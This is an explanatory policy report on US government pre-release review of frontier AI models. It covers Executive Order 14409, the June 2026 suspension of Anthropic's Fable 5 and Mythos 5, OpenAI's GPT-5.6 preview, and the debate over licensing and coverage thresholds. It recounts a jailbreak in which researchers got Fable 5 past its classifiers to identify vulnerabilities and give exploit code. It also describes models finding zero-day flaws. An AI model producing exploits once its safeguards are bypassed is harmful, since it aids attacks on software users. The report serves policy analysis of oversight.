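# Design goals for government pre-release review of frontier AI models

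## What pre-release review is and how the United States came to have it

In pre-release review, a government, or someone acting for it, examines an artificial intelligence model before the developer makes it widely available. Governments review frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their day. Only a few companies build them. The American companies most involved so far are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google. Before 2026, the US government had early access to some of their new models under voluntary agreements with a small testing office in the Commerce Department. In June 2026, President Trump put the practice into an executive order, and ten days later the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

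The immediate reason for all this was computer security. Software contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider crash a system, read its data or take control of it. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to attack the system. Models that program well have turned out to be good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. People can use this skill to repair systems or to attack them, so a reviewer learns little from knowing only that a model has it.

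Developers try to separate the two uses with safeguards, the measures they add to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. They train some safeguards into the model, so that it declines dangerous requests. Others work from outside the model, such as a classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the exchange and cuts off the answer when it detects something harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behavior, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviors, and acknowledges that probably no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak. A reviewer therefore has to examine both what the model can do without safeguards and how strong the safeguards are, since a model can have alarming results on the first and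 good results on the second.

A government that has examined a model can respond in several ways. It may only observe, using the results to prepare its own networks. It may advise, telling the developer what the testers found but leaving the release decision to the developer. It may delay the release by asking or ordering the developer to wait, or to start with a small group of users before widening access (a staged release). Or it may forbid the release. Under licensing, nobody may release a model, or in stricter versions develop one, until the government has agreed. The executive order of June 2026 provides for observation and leaves room for advice. By the end of that month, officials had also used means other than the order to forbid general access to two models and delay a third.

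### From Mythos Preview to the executive order

The Commerce Department's testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include other frontier developers. Testing continued after Trump rescinded the previous administration's main order on AI safety on January 20, 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic described nearly two years of joint work with the government on testing before deployment.

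A model that Anthropic declined to put on general sale brought the matter to the White House. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Some were in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

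Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable models. A trusted partner is an organization allowed to use a model before the public, usually for this kind of repair work, and the executive order later used the term. At this point Anthropic was staging the release by its own choice, though it said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

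On May 5, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships and completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers could measure the underlying capability. Evaluators from other parts of government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

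Two weeks later the White House prepared to go further. On Wednesday, May 20, it invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the president sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It called off the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently the White House adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead. Days earlier, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from Trump's own movement had urged mandatory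 testing.

Within two weeks, on June 2, Trump privately signed a slightly altered version of the text as Executive Order 14409. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences from the rejected draft. The order cut the government's maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had asked for 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult, where the draft had gone directly to the director of NIST.

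### What Section 3 provides

Most of the order concerns the government's own defenses. Section 2 sets deadlines for strengthening the security of federal networks and creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which agencies and companies are to coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 3 covers pre-release review in less than a page of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

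Three officials are responsible for this work and had 60 days, until August 1, to complete it. They are the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA) and its director, while Homeland Security's part of the work goes through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). All three secretaries must consult the White House Chief of Staff through the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, which had done the testing until then.

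Clause 3(a) requires a classified process for benchmarking models, which means scoring them on a fixed set of tasks. The benchmark must measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model's usefulness for making biological weapons, for example, does not count. The process must also produce a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", the category to which the rest of the section applies. The order contains no number and no further definition. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

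The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. Read strictly, the order has the director decide where the threshold is. It is less explicit about who applies the threshold to a particular model, but it names no one else to do so, and BGR takes the final determination to be the director's. In either case, an intelligence agency decides which products the review covers, using a test whose contents are secret.

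Clause 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, to be designed with the developers, that would let a developer do three things. It could ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. It could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It could also work with the government to select the trusted partners that receive the model early, with the stated purpose of promoting "secure innovation" and strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. The order has no procedure for cases where the developer and the government disagree about a partner.

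The order's period of government access, which lasts up to 30 days, ends when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters counted the government itself as the first trusted partner. Public release comes after release to these partners, and only the government's stage has a time limit. Many reports wrongly place the 30 days just before public release, as Fortune (2026) did on June 26 when it described access "for up to 30 days before broader release". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* is even less precise, mentioning only "prerelease access" of that length.

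The difference matters considerably to a company planning a launch. One developer could give the government a model for the full 30 days, then leave it with trusted partners for another 60, and release it to the public after 90 days. Another could give the government three days and the partners a week, and launch on the tenth day. Both would comply with the order, because it sets a 30-day maximum for one stage and no minimum for any stage. There was similar confusion about the May draft, which commentators usually described as requiring a 90-day wait before release. By BGR's reading, those 90 days also ended with release to trusted partners.

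Under clause 3(c), nothing in Section 3 may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. WilmerHale concluded that the order gives the government no veto over launches and leaves participating developers in control of their release dates. This is correct for Section 3, because all its duties fall on officials and a developer that declines to participate breaks no rule.

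However, the clause establishes only that Section 3 does not authorize licensing. It does not prohibit a restriction based on some other law, and Section 5 preserves whatever authority the law already grants to each department. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court, so a developer could not sue under the order to hold the government to the 30 days.

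### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after the signing, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model with the strongest safeguards the company had yet applied, and it went on general sale. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on those safeguards in the month before launch. To leave a wide margin of safety, it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, accepting that this would annoy users.

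According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own teams had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls on both models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. This directive barred access by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on the market.

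Anthropic says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The company later worked out that the reason was a finding by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner. They had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* also mentions warnings from other companies.

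Anthropic disputed how much the finding mattered. When it repeated the exercise, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If that is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from models on the market. Anthropic ran these tests itself, while its main product was off the market. It also trained a new classifier against the technique and reported that it blocked the method in over 99% of cases but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The public learned of CAISI's verdict from Anthropic. In June, Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the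 executive order into effect.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. About 100 organizations regained access to the model, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, although it had stronger safeguards and was the version the public had been using.

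Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic turned Fable 5 back on the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to the letter, as reported by DW, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments. Anthropic also promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the accompanying safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It said it would also provide staff to work beside the government's evaluators and computing power for their research.

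The government stopped a product already in use rather than blocking its release. It had examined the model beforehand and let the launch go ahead, then acted on a report from another company. Its power to do so came from export-control law, not the new order, whose voluntary framework did not yet exist.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The government turned to OpenAI before it had finished with Anthropic. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

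OpenAI complied, and the following day it opened a preview of the three models in the series, called Sol, Terra and Luna in descending order of capability. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company explained that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. It was starting with a small group "at their request" and had shared the participants' names with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organizations. OpenAI assessed that Sol could find bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but that it did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. The company said it did not want such a process to become the long-term norm, because it kept the tools from cyber defenders and others. It described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with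 the administration on the framework and on a repeatable process for later models.

CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the company had the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). All three models were released generally on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

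The path resembled the one in Section 3, with officials first, selected partners next and the public last. But here the White House approached the developer and asked for a restriction, whereas the order describes developers who may come forward with a model. People disagree about how voluntary such a request can be.

### The framework and what followed

A White House official said that the administration had met the August 1 deadline for the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official mentioned discussions with "many more" companies. The next day, White House staff took industry representatives through the finished text. People briefed at those meetings told Axios that the framework covers only closed models, which developers do not offer for download. The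 White House indicated that it did not plan to publish the document.

More than a month after the framework was completed, sources told Axios for its September *Scoop* (2026) that they still did not know how a developer was supposed to engage the government or who would have access to the models and review them. Clause 3(b) had assigned these matters to the framework. The text was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) took stock of the arrangement in *The Many Open Questions*.

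The testing body changed during the autumn. An Associated Press story of November 8, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It was still a division of the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

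## The aims a review can pursue, and where they conflict

Much of the disagreement over pre-release review comes from people wanting different things out of it. Section 1 of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, commits the government to hardening public and private information systems against attack, protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and cultivating the country's AI capabilities. It also rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and calls for the rapid deployment of the best and most secure technology. It does not list keeping a dangerous model off the market as a purpose. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI.

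For Third Way, a center-left think tank in Washington, that is the main purpose. Its adviser on AI, Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, proposes a review that must answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" and that can stop a model that fails. The framework should have eight attributes:

- Mandatory: it covers every lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, with "frontier" defined by training volume and capability.
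- Comprehensive: an independent evaluation answers the release question before launch.
- Continuous and iterative: evaluation runs throughout development and goes on after release.
- Tiered: trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get the model first.
- Flexible: a decision to block or release a model has a time limit and is reversible as far as possible.
- Transparent: evaluations are as open as practicable, so that the public can understand the decision.
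- Pro-competitive: compliance is not so onerous that it deters responsible competitors.
- Classified and unclassified: evaluators consult the intelligence community and other agencies whose secret information may affect the decision.

These are features of a procedure, and the aims behind them are mostly implicit. Sexton states two outright, warning that an approach without "predictability and equal treatment" will fail. Some of the features are hard to combine. Giving some companies a model first can work against competition, and consulting secret intelligence limits how much of a decision the public can follow.

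OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, instead emphasizes that representative government, not companies acting alone, should decide how society manages the risks. It also calls for transparency, rules that spare startups unnecessary barriers, and institutions that can update their standards. Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same name from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that "adaptive" institutions are also discretionary ones. A body that can revise its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party before it, which will usually be a developer. Khan also notes that OpenAI's proposal defines safety narrowly, leaving out privacy, fraud and discrimination. The executive order is even narrower because its benchmark is cyber-only.

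### Seven aims and what they require

Predictability matters most to developers and to free-market critics of the present arrangement. A review is predictable if a company knows, well before launch, whether its model is covered, what it has to show and when it will get an answer. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that the industry has no public standard for a "safe" or "dangerous" model and cannot tell what the executive branch may do to a model it considers dangerous. A source told Axios (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026) that a standard way to rate the severity of jailbreaks might have averted the June export controls.

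The order most directly serves the aim of giving defenders time. That aim is met if hospitals, banks and software makers fix their flaws before attackers get a comparable model, so a delay helps only if partners use it to make repairs. Section 2 of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

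Third Way aims to keep dangerous models off the market, and Anthropic has proposed a testing regime with the same purpose. Success is hard to observe, because a catastrophe that a reviewer prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen. The drawbacks of holding back a harmless model are much easier to see, so a reviewer faces more pressure to approve models than to block them.

Even people who oppose approval tend to accept that the government should be informed. In Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, supported CAISI's voluntary testing agreements on the grounds that companies do not always know what the government knows about adversaries and about its own systems. To be informed, the government needs access to the model but does not have to approve or reject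 it.

Equal treatment would mean that two models with the same results get the same response. Sexton considers GPT-5.5 about as capable as Fable 5 and asks whether officials would have issued a similar order after a similar phone call about OpenAI's model. Equal treatment also affects public trust, because a government clearance is useful to customers only if reviewers based it on the evidence and not on a company's relationship with the White House. However, more trust is not always better, since people who trust a weak review may take less care.

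Almost everyone claims to want innovation and competition, but a review can preserve one without the other. A costly review might barely slow the largest developers while shutting out smaller ones. OpenAI promises in its blueprint to avoid this, but Khan calls the blueprint's audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" that a startup would meet on entering the frontier tier. Khan says the effect depends on an undefined threshold and on who pays.

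| Aim | What it demands of the procedure | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability for developers | A public definition of covered models, a known standard and a fixed deadline | Secret benchmarks, open-ended testing |
| Time for defenders | Early release to selected partners and enough time for repairs before public release | Equal treatment, quick launches |
| Keeping dangerous models off the market | Tests of the model and its safeguards, a standard for failure, and a power to refuse or withdraw | Freedom to release |
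| Informing the government | Access before release, staff with security clearances, protection for company secrets | A power to refuse, which gives developers a reason to show less |
| Equal treatment | The same tests and thresholds for all, published criteria for partners, reasons for decisions | Early access for some |
| Public trust | Independent reviewers, published findings, monitoring after release | Classified results |
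| Innovation and competition | Narrow coverage, low compliance costs, short reviews | Thorough testing |

### Where the aims conflict

A short review suits developers because they earn back much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this point in June and added that every week of delay shortens that period (quoted in Willison, 2026). IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks", according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. Thorough testing needs more time, and even extensive testing can still miss flaws. Fable 5 had withstood thousands of hours of jailbreak attempts before Amazon's researchers succeeded.

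A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the testers have not finished by then. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer may release the model anyway. Khan concludes that such a review binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. If developers instead had to wait for the testers, an understaffed office would hold up every launch. More funding would ease the problem under either rule. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year. Sexton would also make decisions temporary and continue testing after release, so that less depends on the first few weeks. But reversing a release causes problems too, as Fable 5's users found in June, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

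Secret benchmarks have a reasonable justification. A published set of hacking tasks would show adversaries what the government can and cannot measure, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Semafor suggested in August that obscurity could be strategically valuable for offensive cyber capabilities and defenses. But secrecy also prevents developers from preparing for the test. Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for release.

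Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. These checks would improve the quality of a secret test but would not make it more predictable. To make the review more predictable, the government could keep the test questions secret and publish the rest, including the kinds of ability that count, the consequences of a high score and the time limit.

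Giving defenders a head start means deliberately giving some organizations access before others. The order has no public criteria for choosing these trusted partners. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner imagines the White House secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denying it to the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported this happening, but no published rule would prevent it. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organization does. A power company could then get a model before an advertising company for a reason that both could check.

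Access to the rules has also been unequal. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read the August framework were the large ones, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

Proposals differ most on whether the reviewer should be able to block a release. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Politico that bringing in regulators as advisers before release could be preferable to giving them a veto. As an example, Toner said CISA should have had early access to Mythos so it could coordinate the defense of critical infrastructure. OpenAI would make evaluation compulsory but let the developer release the model whatever the result. Anthropic's plan, which Khan compares to aircraft testing, would let the government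 block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails evaluation. Conner says Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

Giving the government the power to refuse a release could also limit what it learns, because developers would have a reason to show testers only what the rules required. When CAISI signed its May agreements, its tests had no consequences for a launch, so developers risked little by handing over versions of their models without safeguards.

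### The case against approval before release

The skeptics made most of their case in May 2026, after *The New York Times* and Politico reported that the White House was considering mandatory testing and approval. Daniel Castro made the broadest argument in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Center for Data Innovation). He accepts that the cybersecurity concerns are legitimate but expects government approval to be slow, political and largely useless for addressing them.

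The argument about delay is that government review can be much slower than AI development. Developers often produce a new model within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Castro expects the delay, uncertainty and compliance costs to discourage experimentation. Ball adds that investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to the whole world, and that nobody would build them to serve only the hundred or so companies that a government allows to use a model.

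The costs would also fall unevenly. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb these costs much more easily than a startup can. Licensing would also push companies to standardize their products, leaving them fewer ways to compete. Lyons is therefore not surprised that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023, but does not doubt that Altman's concern about safety is genuine.

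Skeptics doubt that review would make models much safer. Developers have not eliminated hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, even with full access to their own models, and Lyons sees no reason to think that a government program could certify a model as safe. Both Lyons and Chilson warn of a "false sense of security". Chilson argues that laboratory tests can reveal only so much about a technology that people will use in many different settings.

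Toner objects that a review at release may come at the wrong time. In Toner's view, many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally. A barrier to release does not address those risks, and it lengthens the time a company has an advanced model that independent experts cannot examine.

The government also cannot review some models. Other countries will keep producing frontier models, and anyone can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Castro compares this to restrictions on encrypted messaging, which burden mainstream American providers while determined criminals find the same technology elsewhere. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models.

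The political objection is that a government able to hold up a product can demand other things from its maker. Castro notes that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have looked very different if officials could easily have blocked all the company's commercial releases. The James Madison Institute points to China, where algorithm registration began as a light requirement that applied after deployment, but regulators then started withholding approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them. Castro also likens models to speech and publishing, which American law generally protects from having to get government approval in advance.

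Castro would rather spend the effort on defense. Critical systems often run on insecure code and outdated equipment, and attackers were exploiting them long before Mythos. Because advanced AI has made such attacks easier, Castro proposes repairing the systems, funding CAISI's evaluations and developing safeguards for specific risks. Lyons adds that Anthropic restricted Mythos without any government mandate. On this view, a company's reputation and commercial interests give it reason to police itself. Lawsuits over actual harm strengthen those incentives and gradually produce industry standards.

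Castro and Chilson both support government testing before release, as long as developers do not then need permission to release the model. Most of their argument therefore does not count against using a review to inform the government or help defenders.

### How supporters of review reply

Sexton mainly replies that the government already has a veto in practice, so a formal process would constrain an existing power. Londoño, who considers drug regulation deeply flawed and a bad model for AI, partly agrees. A process set up by Congress would at least require published reasons and allow appeals, whereas the current one is a "licensing system in disguise" without those protections. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blames legislators for failing to act in time and attributes improvised control to the lack of rules. This is a good argument for replacing informal approval with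 formal approval, but it does not show that either is better than leaving the decision to developers.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that CAISI's testing has not appreciably slowed releases, but he wrote that in May, before any test had affected a launch. The thirteen days that GPT-5.6 spent in limited preview better indicate how long a review with consequences delays a release. That is much shorter than the years that aircraft reviews take, but it is only one case, involving one of the largest developers.

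The existence of foreign and open-weight models is a stronger argument against permanently refusing a release than against briefly delaying it. If an American model is several months ahead, defenders can use those months even though a rival will eventually catch up. A delay doesn't help if attackers already have something as good, which Anthropic said was the case with the Fable 5 jailbreak. A reviewer therefore has to compare a new model with those already available as well as measure it against a fixed threshold.

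Sexton answers the worry about false security by treating a clearance as an assessment that later evidence can overturn, so the Third Way proposal continues oversight after release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, goes further and would put independent examiners inside the companies. It cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. The examiners could also see how a company uses a model internally, which would address much of Toner's objection. The framework would have agencies publish, within six months, a scale of hazard levels with required safeguards for each, like the one the Energy Department uses for nuclear facilities.

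Mowshowitz supports formal review only for the largest models and acknowledges its drawbacks. The public gets useful models later, well-connected companies gain from early access, and foreign customers have more reason to avoid American AI. But Mowshowitz thinks releasing every model unchecked would work only if models stopped becoming more capable.

### The comparison with drug approval

In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that an order might set out a process for releasing future models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". His comparison to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, became the most common comparison in the debate. The White House soon softened this position, and its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, said the administration was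 "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

Opponents also compared AI review to drug approval. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argued that FDA approval had held back promising medicines and that a similar process would hold back AI. Lyons objected that a drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, while a language model has an almost unlimited range of inputs and uses.

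In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compare AI regulation with drug approval. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Companies follow the regulator's testing rules because they cannot sell the product otherwise, and they usually test more than they would by choice. Most of the cost comes from those tests, not the agency's decision. A company with other drugs in development also has a reason to behave well, since it will need approval again.

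Pre-release review of drugs depends on several conditions. The regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it, and can tell when development and testing take place. Scientists know most of what could go wrong and can measure it. Liver damage, for instance, is a familiar risk with established tests, and trials often include enough patients to estimate how likely it is.

Frontier AI fits these conditions badly, first because the product can change after approval. Developers and their customers can retrain a model on new material or connect it to other software, and either change can alter its risks. It is then unclear when a modified model needs a new approval, or whether test results for one version apply to another, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. An unreleased model can also be dangerous because someone might steal and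 use it, whereas a drug that fails its trials can be kept off the market and do no harm. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval would have to come before some kinds of development, such as a large training run.

Measuring the risk is harder still. Nobody can assign a probability to some possible harms from AI, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, mostly covers dangers the testers have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A benchmark limited to hacking, like the one in the executive order, avoids part of this difficulty because testers can check whether an exploit works. But testers still cannot use it to predict how often people will use the model for attacks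 or how much damage those attacks will do.

Enforcement takes resources and cooperation that AI regulators do not yet have. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of indicators to them every quarter. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish their tests after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of 85 commitments to further research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 five years later. An AI developer could also move to a country with weaker rules, although the computing power needed to train a frontier model makes large projects easier to detect.

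Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that none of this proves approval impossible. Drug regulation took decades to develop. The 1906 law let the federal government inspect and remove most drugs only after they were on the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress also required proof of effectiveness. European countries long had looser rules, but they moved toward the American standard rather than lowering it to theirs.

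This history suggests starting with lighter requirements, such as registration and reporting, and using them to learn how to test models and what to prohibit. Carpenter and Ezell see a serious problem with that approach, which is that regulators may not be able to recover if the worst risks materialize early. That is a reason to begin with stricter rules, before anyone knows how to make them work well.

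## Predictability for developers: coverage, standards and deadlines

Months before a launch, a developer commits money and staff, reserves computing capacity for customers, signs contracts and schedules the next training run. To fit a government review into those plans, it needs to know whether the review covers its model, what standards the model must meet, how long the review will take and what each result will lead to. One missing answer can make the others useless. For example, a company that knows the review lasts 30 days still cannot set a launch date if nobody has decided what happens when it ends.

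For much of the summer of 2026, American developers could not answer any of these questions with confidence. On July 2, *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (The News International, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that talks with the companies were meant to establish benchmarks and timelines. On July 29, three days before the framework was due, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process and the meaning of "frontier model" among the open questions.

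### Four ways to decide which models are covered

Laws most often define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets the threshold at 10^26 and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. A compute threshold makes coverage predictable because a developer knows its compute budget before training starts. Under the EU law, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

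But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and the first model's compute does not appear in the second's total. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, discusses Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba did this to Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less useful over time, because better methods make the models below it more dangerous and cheaper hardware lets unremarkable models exceed it. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* summarizes the EU's partial remedy, which lets officials adjust the threshold and designate a model regardless of its compute. These powers keep the rule current, but a developer below the threshold can no longer be sure that it is exempt.

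A second kind of rule is based on the company's spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ramakrishnan and Ball, 2025) suggests a trigger based on annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an example. A company knows its own budget, and accountants can check it. A large developer would find it hard to hide spending on that scale, but it might book some of it under another heading or in an affiliate, so the rule would have to cover the whole corporate group. A company's spending doesn't show what a particular model can do, however. The rule would cover a simple translation tool from a company above the threshold but miss a model that is good at hacking from a company below it.

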